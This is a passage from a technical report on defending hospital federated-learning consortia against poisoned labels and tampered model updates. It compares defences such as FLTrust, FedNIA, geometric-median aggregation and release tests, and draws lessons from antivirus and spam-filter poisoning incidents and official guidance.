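With β = 0.5, the weight of a site that contributes nothing falls from 0.10 to 0.05 after one round and 0.025 after two. If a site's update would increase the loss, the orchestrator leaves the update out of that round. Reducing weights gradually protects honest sites, whose updates are noisy and occasionally make the model worse. Molodtsov and colleagues acknowledge that it also lets malicious sites keep some of their weight during an attack.

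The proof requires only one honest site, but its error bound grows with the differences between honest sites. The method reportedly outperforms earlier ones on CIFAR-10 and on heart recordings from medical institutions.

### Probing models with noise

An orchestrator may have no trusted scans at all. Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2025), in *FedNIA*, propose that it run the models on random noise and examine how their internal layers respond:

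1. The orchestrator generates 100 inputs of random noise.
2. It runs the global model and every local model on them, and averages each model's activations, which are the values that its artificial neurons produce.
3. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the global model's activations.
4. It passes each local model's activations through the autoencoder. A large reconstruction error means that the local model responds to noise differently from the global one.
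5. It rejects every site whose error is more than two standard deviations above the mean, and averages the rest.

The experiments on the FedNIA defence used 50 sites whose data differed moderately (α = 0.5), and 2% to 20% of the sites were malicious. FedNIA ranked first against label flipping, backdoors and corrupted images on all three datasets, although its lead over the geometric median against backdoors was not statistically significant. Its accuracy changed little as the number of attackers grew. The paper reports a test with "adaptive" attackers, but these attackers did not know which defence the orchestrator used. It leaves extreme data imbalance to future work.

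The rule in step 5 would not suit a small consortium. The paper justifies the threshold with Cantelli's inequality, which implies that fewer than a fifth of any set of numbers can lie more than two standard deviations above the mean. With ten hospitals, the orchestrator could reject at most one update per round, so two colluding hospitals would always get at least one through. With five or fewer, it could never reject any.

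The rule can also reject a hospital for a small difference in error. If nine hospitals had an error of 0.10 and the tenth had 0.13, the threshold would be 0.121 and the rule would reject the tenth.

### Asking the other hospitals

Hospitals could also test one another's models. Each hospital would upload its local model, the others would run it on their own labelled scans and report a score, and the orchestrator would accept the model if the median score was high enough. Some designs also store each model's digital fingerprint and scores in a shared ledger, such as a blockchain, so that nobody can change them later.

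When ten hospitals each test the other nine hospitals' local models, they run 90 tests per round. Each hospital therefore sees the others' models, from which an intruder might extract information about patients. The ledger does not ensure that the scores are true, because it also preserves any false scores a dishonest hospital submits.

Majority judgement is a particular problem with rare diseases. Suppose only two of the ten hospitals treat a certain tumour, and one of them submits a model that has learned to recognise it. Only one of the nine hospitals judging the model has scans that would show the improvement. If the model is slightly worse on ordinary scans, its median score will fall.

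### Why an honest hospital may look hostile

Active learning probably makes all these checks less reliable. The experiments did not include an acquisition function, so this is an inference from how the methods work.

In the FLTrust example, suppose the first parameter matters mainly for common tumours and the second for a rare one. A hospital whose acquisition function has selected almost only cases of the rare tumour might send the update (−0.1, 1). This update would get a trust score of zero, so the orchestrator would discard it even though it would be the most useful to the model.

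Cao and colleagues tested a related mismatch by skewing the reference set instead of the sites' data. They took a growing share of the set from a single tissue type. An even sample would contain 12.5% of each type. The table gives test accuracy on the tissue images.

| Share from one tissue type | No attack | Updates designed against FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 90% | 87% |
| 40% | 89% | 86% |
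| 60% | 87% | 11% |
| 80% | 87% | 11% |
| 100% | 11% | 11% |

FLTrust tolerated a reference set in which 40% of the examples were of one type. At 60%, it still worked without an attack but collapsed under one, so an orchestrator that measured accuracy only in the absence of attacks would have missed the weakness. The paper's formal guarantee does not apply here because it assumes that the reference set and every site's data come from the same distribution, whereas an acquisition function selects unrepresentative data by design.

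Small labelled sets are less of a concern by themselves, since FLTrust worked with about 100 images per site, although those images were not chosen for being difficult.

The labelled sets also change with every query round, so a hospital's record may be a poor guide to its next updates. If a new batch of rare cases made the updates from a hospital without a long record look wrong, the rule of Muñoz-González and colleagues could block that hospital after five communication rounds, probably well before its radiologists labelled more cases.

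The orchestrator could run the same acquisition function on a larger trusted pool, so that its own update would be skewed in a similar way to the hospitals' updates. When a hospital's update looks suspicious, it could also ask for a second opinion on that hospital's latest labels before excluding it. Both ideas need testing, and the second does little against a hospital that controls the second opinions.

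### Attacks designed around the checks

*PoiSAFL* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) tested an attack on federations that used several kinds of defence. The attack pushes the global model towards wrong answers while keeping each malicious model's loss, confidence and distance from other models, which defences examine, within the range of honest models.

Of the federation's 60 sites, 20% were malicious. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the global model lost on traffic signs when the sites' data differed. Without an attack, accuracy was between 82% and 87%.

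| Defence | Label flipping | PoiSAFL, defence unknown to attacker | PoiSAFL, type of defence known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.2 | 17.4 | 59.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.4 | 18.6 | 65.1 |
| Shrinking large updates | 0.4 | 11.6 | 65.8 |
| Comparison with a trusted update (AFLGuard) | 0.2 | 8.2 | 49.3 |
| Loss on trusted data (LFR) | 0.5 | 12.2 | 70.8 |
| Loss and confidence on trusted data (Sageflow) | 0.4 | 14.6 | 78.2 |

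These defences all appear to work when tested only against label flipping. PoiSAFL did several times more harm when the attacker knew the type of defence, because the attacker could stop disguising properties that the defence did not check. AFLGuard, the defence in the table most closely related to FLTrust, performed best in both columns, but the model still lost about half its accuracy in the worse one. On clothing images, PoiSAFL lowered accuracy by up to 78 percentage points even when the attacker did not know the defence.

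These results come from a semi-asynchronous federation, in which the orchestrator combines whatever updates have arrived after a fixed time. The malicious sites delivered an update in every round, while the slowest honest sites took six rounds to deliver one. By a rough calculation from the stated speeds, the malicious sites, 20% of the total, supplied about 38% of the updates. A consortium that waits for all ten hospitals would not give an attacker this advantage.

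With 20% of sites malicious, FLTrust lost at most four points against Cao and colleagues' own adaptive attack, though they concede that stronger attacks may exist. The gap between that result and AFLGuard's may come from the setting, the defence or the attack. Finding out would require testing PoiSAFL's approach against FLTrust with every site taking part in every round.

### What secure aggregation hides

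Every check described so far needs the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. FLTrust compares each update with a reference update of its own, FedNIA runs each local model, and keeping a record of the sites' behaviour requires knowing which site did what. The hospitals therefore have to choose between hiding their updates from the orchestrator and letting it check them for poisoning, unless they can limit an update without revealing it.

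In *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019) compute an approximate geometric median from secure averages. The orchestrator sends the sites a guess, and each site divides its usual weight by the distance between the guess and its own model. The sites then compute a secure average with the new weights, and this average becomes the next guess.

Take the five hospitals from the earlier example, which return 1, 1, 1, 5 and −100, and let the first guess be 0. Their distances are 1, 1, 1, 5 and 100, so their weights are 1, 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.01. The next guess is

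(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 3.21 = 0.93

and the one after that is 1.00, the exact median. Pillutla and colleagues found that three secure averages per round were usually enough, which makes communication about three times as expensive.

However, this defence depends on the attacker reporting its weight honestly. If the fifth hospital claims a weight of 1 instead of 0.01, the first result is (4 − 100)/4.2, or about −23. Pillutla and colleagues state that the method tolerates poisoned data and tampered models, but not a site that also cheats during the aggregation. Someone in control of the hospital's software could cheat in this way, but a bribed annotator or an outside supplier could not.

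In their experiments, the geometric median did little better than the plain mean against poisoned data when the model was a neural network. Against tampered models, the mean mostly failed and the geometric median still worked. The method is therefore most useful against an attacker who edits the model but then follows the aggregation procedure, which seems odd for a deliberate attack but natural for a software fault.

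A zero-knowledge proof could enforce a limit on the length of each hospital's update during aggregation. The hospital proves to the orchestrator that its hidden update is within the limit, without revealing anything else about it. If the limit is 1 and ten hospitals have equal weight, a single hospital can add at most 0.1 to the length of the average.

The hospital has to produce such a proof every round, and the orchestrator has to check it. The work grows with the number of parameters, and even ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, has about 11 million. The proof limits only the size of an update, and PoiSAFL did severe damage despite such a limit.

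Trusted hardware could support a fuller check. Some processors have a sealed area, called a secure enclave, that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The hospitals could send encrypted updates to an enclave at the orchestrator. The enclave would run FLTrust or FedNIA on them and release only the combined model. Pillutla and colleagues suggest using enclaves to extend their own method to sites that cheat during aggregation. The hospitals would have to buy or rent suitable processors, accept slower computation, and trust the manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves, so enclaves protect the updates less well than a cryptographic mask does.

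An enclave at each hospital could prove that the hospital ran the prescribed training program, but not that the labels were correct.

### Capping declared label counts

An orchestrator that allowed each hospital 100 queries can refuse to count more than 100 labels from any of them, but a hospital can still overstate its count up to that limit. If nine honest hospitals each completed 60 labels and the tenth completed 20 but declared 100, the tenth would have 16% of the weight instead of 4%.

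Weighting all hospitals equally removes the incentive to overstate label counts, but gives a hospital with 20 labels as much influence as one with 100. FLTrust and the coordinate-wise median ignore the declared counts. The geometric median of Pillutla and colleagues uses them, and its protection ends once malicious sites hold half the total weight. In the earlier example, the hospital that declared 1,000 labels while the others declared 100 each would hold 53% of the weight and could control the result alone.

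Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update from the server, so a cap on the number of labels a hospital can declare gives little protection unless the hospital also proves that its update is within a size limit. Without that proof, a hospital can multiply its update by ten and have the same effect as if it had declared ten times as many labels.

### Checking a model before release

The orchestrator can also run a set of tests on the combined model and keep the previous version in use until the new one passes. This works under secure aggregation because the tests require only the sum of the updates. An attack like PoiSAFL may get every malicious update past the filters, but the tests would clearly show a 50-point loss in accuracy.

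In federated active learning, the new model should pass these tests before it ranks any scans, not just before doctors use it. Otherwise the hospitals could use a whole round of labelling on scans that a corrupted model picked. Slow tests have a drawback too, since the old model would choose the next scans to label.

The tests must cover each class separately, which requires more data than FLTrust uses. The table compares two reference sets for a hypothetical model that normally recognises 90% of malignant scans but only 70% after an attack.

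| Malignant scans in the reference set | Errors that block the release | Good model blocked | Damaged model blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 or more | 1% | 35% |
| 100 | 17 or more | 2% | 99.9% |

With a reference set of 100 scans, 10 of them malignant, the damaged model would pass about two times in three. The hospitals could add results from their own scans, and the orchestrator could discard the highest and lowest figures in case a hospital is lying, but a backdoor could still go undetected.

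When a model fails, the orchestrator cannot identify which hospital caused the failure. With ten hospitals, it could run the full training ten times, leaving out a different hospital each time, and see which omission repairs the model. If two hospitals are colluding, leaving out one may not be enough, and testing every pair would take 45 runs. Under secure aggregation, this retraining also weakens privacy, because subtracting the sum of updates without a hospital from the sum with it gives an estimate of that hospital's update.

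### Tracing, rolling back and retraining

Sometimes false labels are discovered only later, perhaps when a second radiologist reviews old scans. Suppose an annotator at one hospital began deliberately mislabelling scans in query round 4 and the hospital finds out after round 12. The federation has gathered 9,000 labels since the mislabelling began, at most 900 of them from that annotator.

To find those 900, the hospital needs a log of who labelled each scan and when. The orchestrator needs a copy of each released model and a list of the sites that contributed to it. A shared ledger would help here because a dishonest hospital could not rewrite its entries.

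The orchestrator can then temporarily restore the model from round 3 while honest radiologists relabel the 900 scans or the hospital removes them. The federation retrains afterwards. If it already trains the model from scratch in each query round, one run on the corrected labels is enough. If the model carries over from round to round, the federation should restart from the round 3 model, because a backdoor might survive further training on clean labels.

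Subtracting the bad hospital's old updates is an unreliable shortcut because the other nine hospitals computed all their later updates from a model that the bad hospital's updates had already changed. Under secure aggregation, the orchestrator cannot subtract them at all, because it never received them individually.

Retraining does not undo the corrupted model's influence on which scans were chosen for the other 8,100 labels. Those labels are correct, but hardly any of them may be for scans of a rare tumour that the model had confidently called benign, so the retrained model would have too few examples to learn from. The federation would need to run new queries with the repaired model and add some randomly chosen scans.

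If the hospital itself was compromised, the orchestrator cannot confirm that the hospital corrected anything. The orchestrator can retrain without that hospital, which also means losing its unpoisoned labels, or readmit it after outside radiologists have checked a sample of its scans on site.

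## What deployed systems, recorded incidents and official guidance show

Hospitals now run federated learning on real patients' records, though mostly in pilot projects. *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics* describes the applications it reviews as early-stage. It is unclear whether any working federation also uses active learning to choose which data to label. The practical evidence therefore comes from federations that do not appear to use it, and from antivirus and email companies, which have long relied on labels from outsiders.

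### Hospital federations in 2025 and 2026

The Cancer AI Alliance connects four American cancer centres: Fred Hutch, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins. Dana-Farber says the centres' de-identified records cover more than a million patients, and that the alliance plans to support dozens of models and admit more centres.

Fred Hutch (2026) describes one of the eight pilot projects, which aims to build a model that finds the cancer patients at highest risk of damage from bone tumours. Up to half of patients whose cancer has spread develop these tumours, which can cause fractures. Early radiotherapy might prevent some of this damage, but there are too many patients to treat them all. The researchers develop the model on Fred Hutch's data, then train it jointly with the other centres, each using about 70% of its records. Once the model predicts well on those records, the centres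 test it on the remaining 30%.

This test should reveal an attack that makes the shared model worse at honest centres. It would be less useful at a centre with false labels, because the same people or software probably labelled both parts of the data. If someone there recorded every fracture of a certain kind as "no fracture", a model that learned the error would also score well on the 30%.

Fred Hutch does not describe a step in which the platform chooses records for labelling. The bone project may not need one, since hospitals record fractures during routine care. Active learning is more useful for scans that a specialist has to label, but the alliance's first projects use structured data.

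Other federations are at a similar stage. Seven European hospitals are testing a cardiology platform, DataTools4Heart, with real clinical data (ICT&health, *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform*, September 2026). The European Health Data Space, an EU initiative for exchanging health data across borders, is also testing a federated model (*The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*). Canada is backing 14 projects with 55 partners (ICT&health, *Canada builds national health data network for AI*).

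### What a working orchestrator does

Most of an orchestrator's daily work is administrative. ASSIST-IoT's *FL Orchestrator*, the documentation for software from a connected-devices project, lists scheduling, delivering the initial model, setting the rules for when training stops, and handling errors. An operator picks a model from a repository and presses a button to train it. The button stays disabled until someone has saved a configuration for that model, and the screen updates after each round.

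The documentation mentions no defence against poisoning. It describes an early version and leaves several sections to be completed after release, so it is weak evidence about other platforms. But *Safeguarding biomedical AI* reports that federated averaging remains the baseline algorithm in biomedical work, and federated averaging alone does nothing to stop a tampered update. A consortium would need to check which defences its platform turns on by default.

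*Safeguarding biomedical AI* also describes authentication, logging and fault tolerance as necessary for reliable deployment. Fault tolerance lets training continue when a site's computer fails or its connection drops. It would not normally stop a poisoned update, which can arrive on time and in the right format.

Digital Health Discovery Platform's *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action* (October 2026) describes how the Canadian platform, which was still in development, controls access. A central hub checks users' identities and permissions. It receives only summary information from each hospital, such as table names, record counts and date ranges. Researchers need approval from every hospital involved to analyse the records. The software at each hospital connects only to approved data sources and searches for names, health numbers and dates of birth.

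These measures keep strangers out and patients' details in. They would not stop an authorised employee from entering false diagnoses.

Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, give the most practical advice for organisers. They recommend a written agreement between the sites that includes a plan for responding to poisoning, with conditions for restoring an earlier model and for removing a site's influence from the model. They also recommend fixing the versions of the data and code before a large training run, recording both with every model, and regularly reviewing logs for jobs that do not fit a project's description.

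Active learning complicates version control because the labelled data change in every query round. Ten hospitals running 12 rounds would create 120 versions of their labelled sets. Without a record of which version each hospital used, investigators could not tell which models had learned from a batch of false labels.

Ellrott and colleagues also propose a fairness audit that measures the model's performance at each site and for each patient group, and halts aggregation when the gaps between them exceed a set limit. If the audit separated results by disease, it might reveal an attack on one class. However, a dishonest hospital could stop everyone's training by reporting very poor results. The orchestrator would need to investigate such reports before accepting them, perhaps by sending an outside radiologist.

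### Why poisoning may go unreported

A lack of public reports would be weak evidence that nobody is poisoning these federations. The orchestrator may notice that a model has got worse, but it cannot inspect the records to find out why. Ellrott and colleagues point out that genuine differences between sites, such as different equipment or patients, can damage a model much as poisoning does. They suggest comparing changes in performance with the list of sites that contributed to each round. This could show where a problem came from, but not whether anyone intended it.

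Suppose honest radiologists at the ten hospitals mislabel 5% of scans, or about 50 in 1,000. If a bribed annotator adds ten more wrong labels, the total rises to about 60, which could easily happen by chance. Someone would have to relabel all 1,000 scans to find even that difference. A backdoor might cause no visible errors until the attacker uses it, and a hospital that did find one might not want to tell its patients.

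Antivirus companies are easier to study. They can open the files they receive, and customers complain quickly when a product blocks a harmless program.

### Copied labels in the antivirus industry

Antivirus companies exchange suspicious files and their verdicts on them, for example through VirusTotal, a Google service that runs each submitted file through many companies' scanners and shares the results. A verdict of "malicious" or "harmless" is a label that other companies can copy.

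Kalkuhl (2010), an analyst at the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, described a test of this copying by a German computer magazine. The magazine created a harmless file, had Kaspersky deliberately flag it as malicious, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it.

Kaspersky also ran its own test. Reuters reported that the company created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal they were malicious, and that within a week and a half, up to 14 other companies had declared all ten dangerous. Kaspersky later told SecurityWeek there were 20 files. Both figures could be right if it uploaded 20 files and falsely flagged only ten of them.

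Most or all of the agreement among the 14 companies probably came from one false label, so it was much weaker evidence than it appeared. If the companies had examined the file independently, each with a 1% chance of mistaking it for malware, the probability of all 14 doing so would have been 1 in 10²⁸. Three annotators who consult the same language model could mislead a hospital in the same way.

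Kalkuhl blamed the way magazines and laboratories tested antivirus products. The testers had too many files to examine, so they treated many as malicious just because several scanners detected them. A company that correctly passed a harmless file would then lose marks. ActiveLab could penalise an honest radiologist in a similar way if most of the others had copied a wrong answer.

False labels can also spread without anyone lying. The chief executive of Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified clean files and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files as malicious at first, and a week later half of all the products did, although Dr.Web had never flagged them.

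In *Cascading false positives*, a joint statement on Securelist, analysts from Kaspersky and its competitor ESET agreed that running many scanners is useful for a first look at a file but not for confirming that it is malicious. They recommended testing products on small sets of properly checked files. A federation's reference set serves a similar purpose, as long as its labels do not come from the annotators or models it is meant to check.

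### The attacks of 2013

After these tests, Microsoft suffered a real attack. On 7 March 2013, its antivirus software began to treat three legitimate programs, including an installer for a Brother printer, as malware. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that this affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Microsoft corrected the errors within eight hours. It then discovered that, the day before the errors began, someone had fed its automated systems hundreds of harmless files altered to contain fragments of the patterns that antivirus products use to recognise malware.

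This resembles an outside supplier's attack on a hospital. The attacker had no access to Microsoft's labels but altered the files so that an automatic annotator mislabelled them. The wrong labels then affected similar-looking genuine files.

Batchelder told Reuters that it took about six hours to trace the problem to an altered copy of the printer software. Microsoft's engineers could compare the altered copy with the original directly, but an orchestrator would have to ask each hospital to make that comparison, and one of the hospitals might be the attacker.

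Other companies had similar problems. AVG received waves of bad files about four times a year for about four years, according to its former technology chief. The waves stopped after the company added special filters and improved its detection. Kaspersky says an unknown party tricked it in November 2012 into flagging files, including some from the Steam gaming platform.

In August 2015, Reuters published allegations by two anonymous former Kaspersky employees that the company had run a secret campaign to make rivals' products flag harmless files. They said the campaign ran on and off for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013, and was partly meant to punish companies that copied Kaspersky's work. Kaspersky denied the allegations, calling them "meritless and simply false".

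The allegations remain unproven. Reuters had no evidence connecting Kaspersky with the attack on Microsoft. A manager at the security company Symantec said that its own investigation had identified some suspects, but not Kaspersky. Dr.Web's chief executive also doubted the allegations, though he agreed that many companies copied labels. The attacks on Microsoft and AVG were real, and the failure to identify the culprit shows how hard attribution can be, even for experts who have the poisoned files.

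Microsoft's response is more useful to a federation. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) lists several changes. Companies sharing files would have to attest where they found them. Microsoft's automated rules would stop giving credit for other companies' detections, and Microsoft would monitor data from customers' computers for anomalies. VirusTotal later asked major software makers for information about their genuine files, so it could tag those files and warn antivirus companies to ignore false alarms about them.

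Hospitals could likewise record the source of every scan and count copied labels only once. They would find it harder to imitate VirusTotal's list, because software makers know which files they published, but nobody has an equally reliable list of which patients have tumours.

### False reports to spam filters

Email users act as annotators when they mark messages as spam or not spam. Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, reports in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that advanced groups of spammers regularly mark huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This is label flipping against a system in everyday use, though Bursztein does not report how much the attempts affected the filter.

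Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group can supply, testing each new filter on a trusted set of messages, and comparing its decisions with those of the old filter on the same traffic. An orchestrator could use all three. The comparison needs no labels, so each hospital could run the old and new models on its unlabelled pool and report how often their predictions differ. If they usually differ on 2% of scans after a round of labelling and suddenly differ on 9%, the orchestrator could delay the release and investigate. It could use the median report to limit the effect of one dishonest hospital, but the check would probably still miss a backdoor.

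A spammer can also poison a filter with correctly labelled messages. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) tested this on SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads. The attack messages were genuine spam but contained tens of thousands of words that also occur in ordinary mail. After training on them, the filter treated those words as signs of spam and misclassified so many legitimate messages that it was no longer worth using. The attack needed only 101 messages in a training set of about 10,000.

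The 1% figure is misleading because the messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the training set, they contained over six times as many words as all the other messages combined. Limiting the number of examples from one source therefore does not always limit its influence.

Nelson and colleagues' main defence trains a spam filter with and without each new message, and rejects messages that make it noticeably less accurate. Checking 100 scans this way would mean training a neural network about 100 extra times. A hospital could instead leave out one supplier or one annotator at a time, which might take only five or ten runs. The hospital would need some trusted labels to judge the results.

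### What official texts ask for

The official guidance contains little that is specific to federations, and many of its recommendations require access to the training data. The table divides the work between an orchestrator and the hospitals.

| Text | Legal force | What the orchestrator can do | What the hospitals must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks (2025) | Voluntary | Use robust aggregation and inspect the finished model | Clean the training data |
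| Guidance on AI data security from US and allied agencies (2025) | Voluntary | Control access, keep logs and require signed records of each dataset version | Trace where scans came from and look for anomalies |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for high-risk systems | Limit each site's influence, test models and restore earlier versions | Find and correct false labels |

NIST's document classifies attacks and possible countermeasures but imposes no duties. For federated learning, NIST discusses robust aggregation and warns that determined attackers can get around it. It considers limiting the size of updates and adding noise for privacy to be only partial protection, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat. PoiSAFL's results support this caution.

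The second text, *AI Data Security*, came out in May 2025 from the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends tracking where data comes from, using cryptographic hashes to detect changes, and signing each approved revision. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code.

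An orchestrator can apply this advice without seeing any scans. After each query round, every hospital could compute a hash of its labelled set, sign it and send it to the orchestrator. If an intruder later changed any labels, the set would no longer match its hash. But if an annotator had deliberately entered false labels from the start, the hospital would send a valid hash of those false labels. The agencies also recommend searching for anomalous data and removing it before training, which only the hospitals can do.

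Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately protected against attempts to manipulate their training data. Where appropriate, this must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve such attacks. Article 10 adds that training data should be as free of errors as possible, and explicitly covers labelling. Both duties fall on the provider, broadly the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name.

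If the orchestrator is the provider, it can meet much of Article 15 through release tests, limits on each hospital's influence and a plan for restoring an earlier model. It would also need contracts that require the hospitals to check the labels and let outside specialists inspect a sample on site. It is not yet clear whether regulators would consider this enough.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, and probably applies to software for reading scans. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so some of today's hospital pilots may never have to comply unless doctors start using their models.

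EU data protection law already applies to federations that process identifiable records. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* (Casaletto, Bernier and colleagues, 2023) explains that organisations which jointly decide how to use such records must agree on who is responsible for what. Any one of them can be liable for all the harm from a breach unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. This gives every hospital a reason to want detailed logs, although the rule covers misuse of personal data, not a model's wrong predictions.

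To defend against poisoning, Casaletto and colleagues recommend limiting each contributor's influence, examining each contributor's updates separately, and looking for outliers once the model is complete. Secure aggregation would prevent the orchestrator from examining individual updates.
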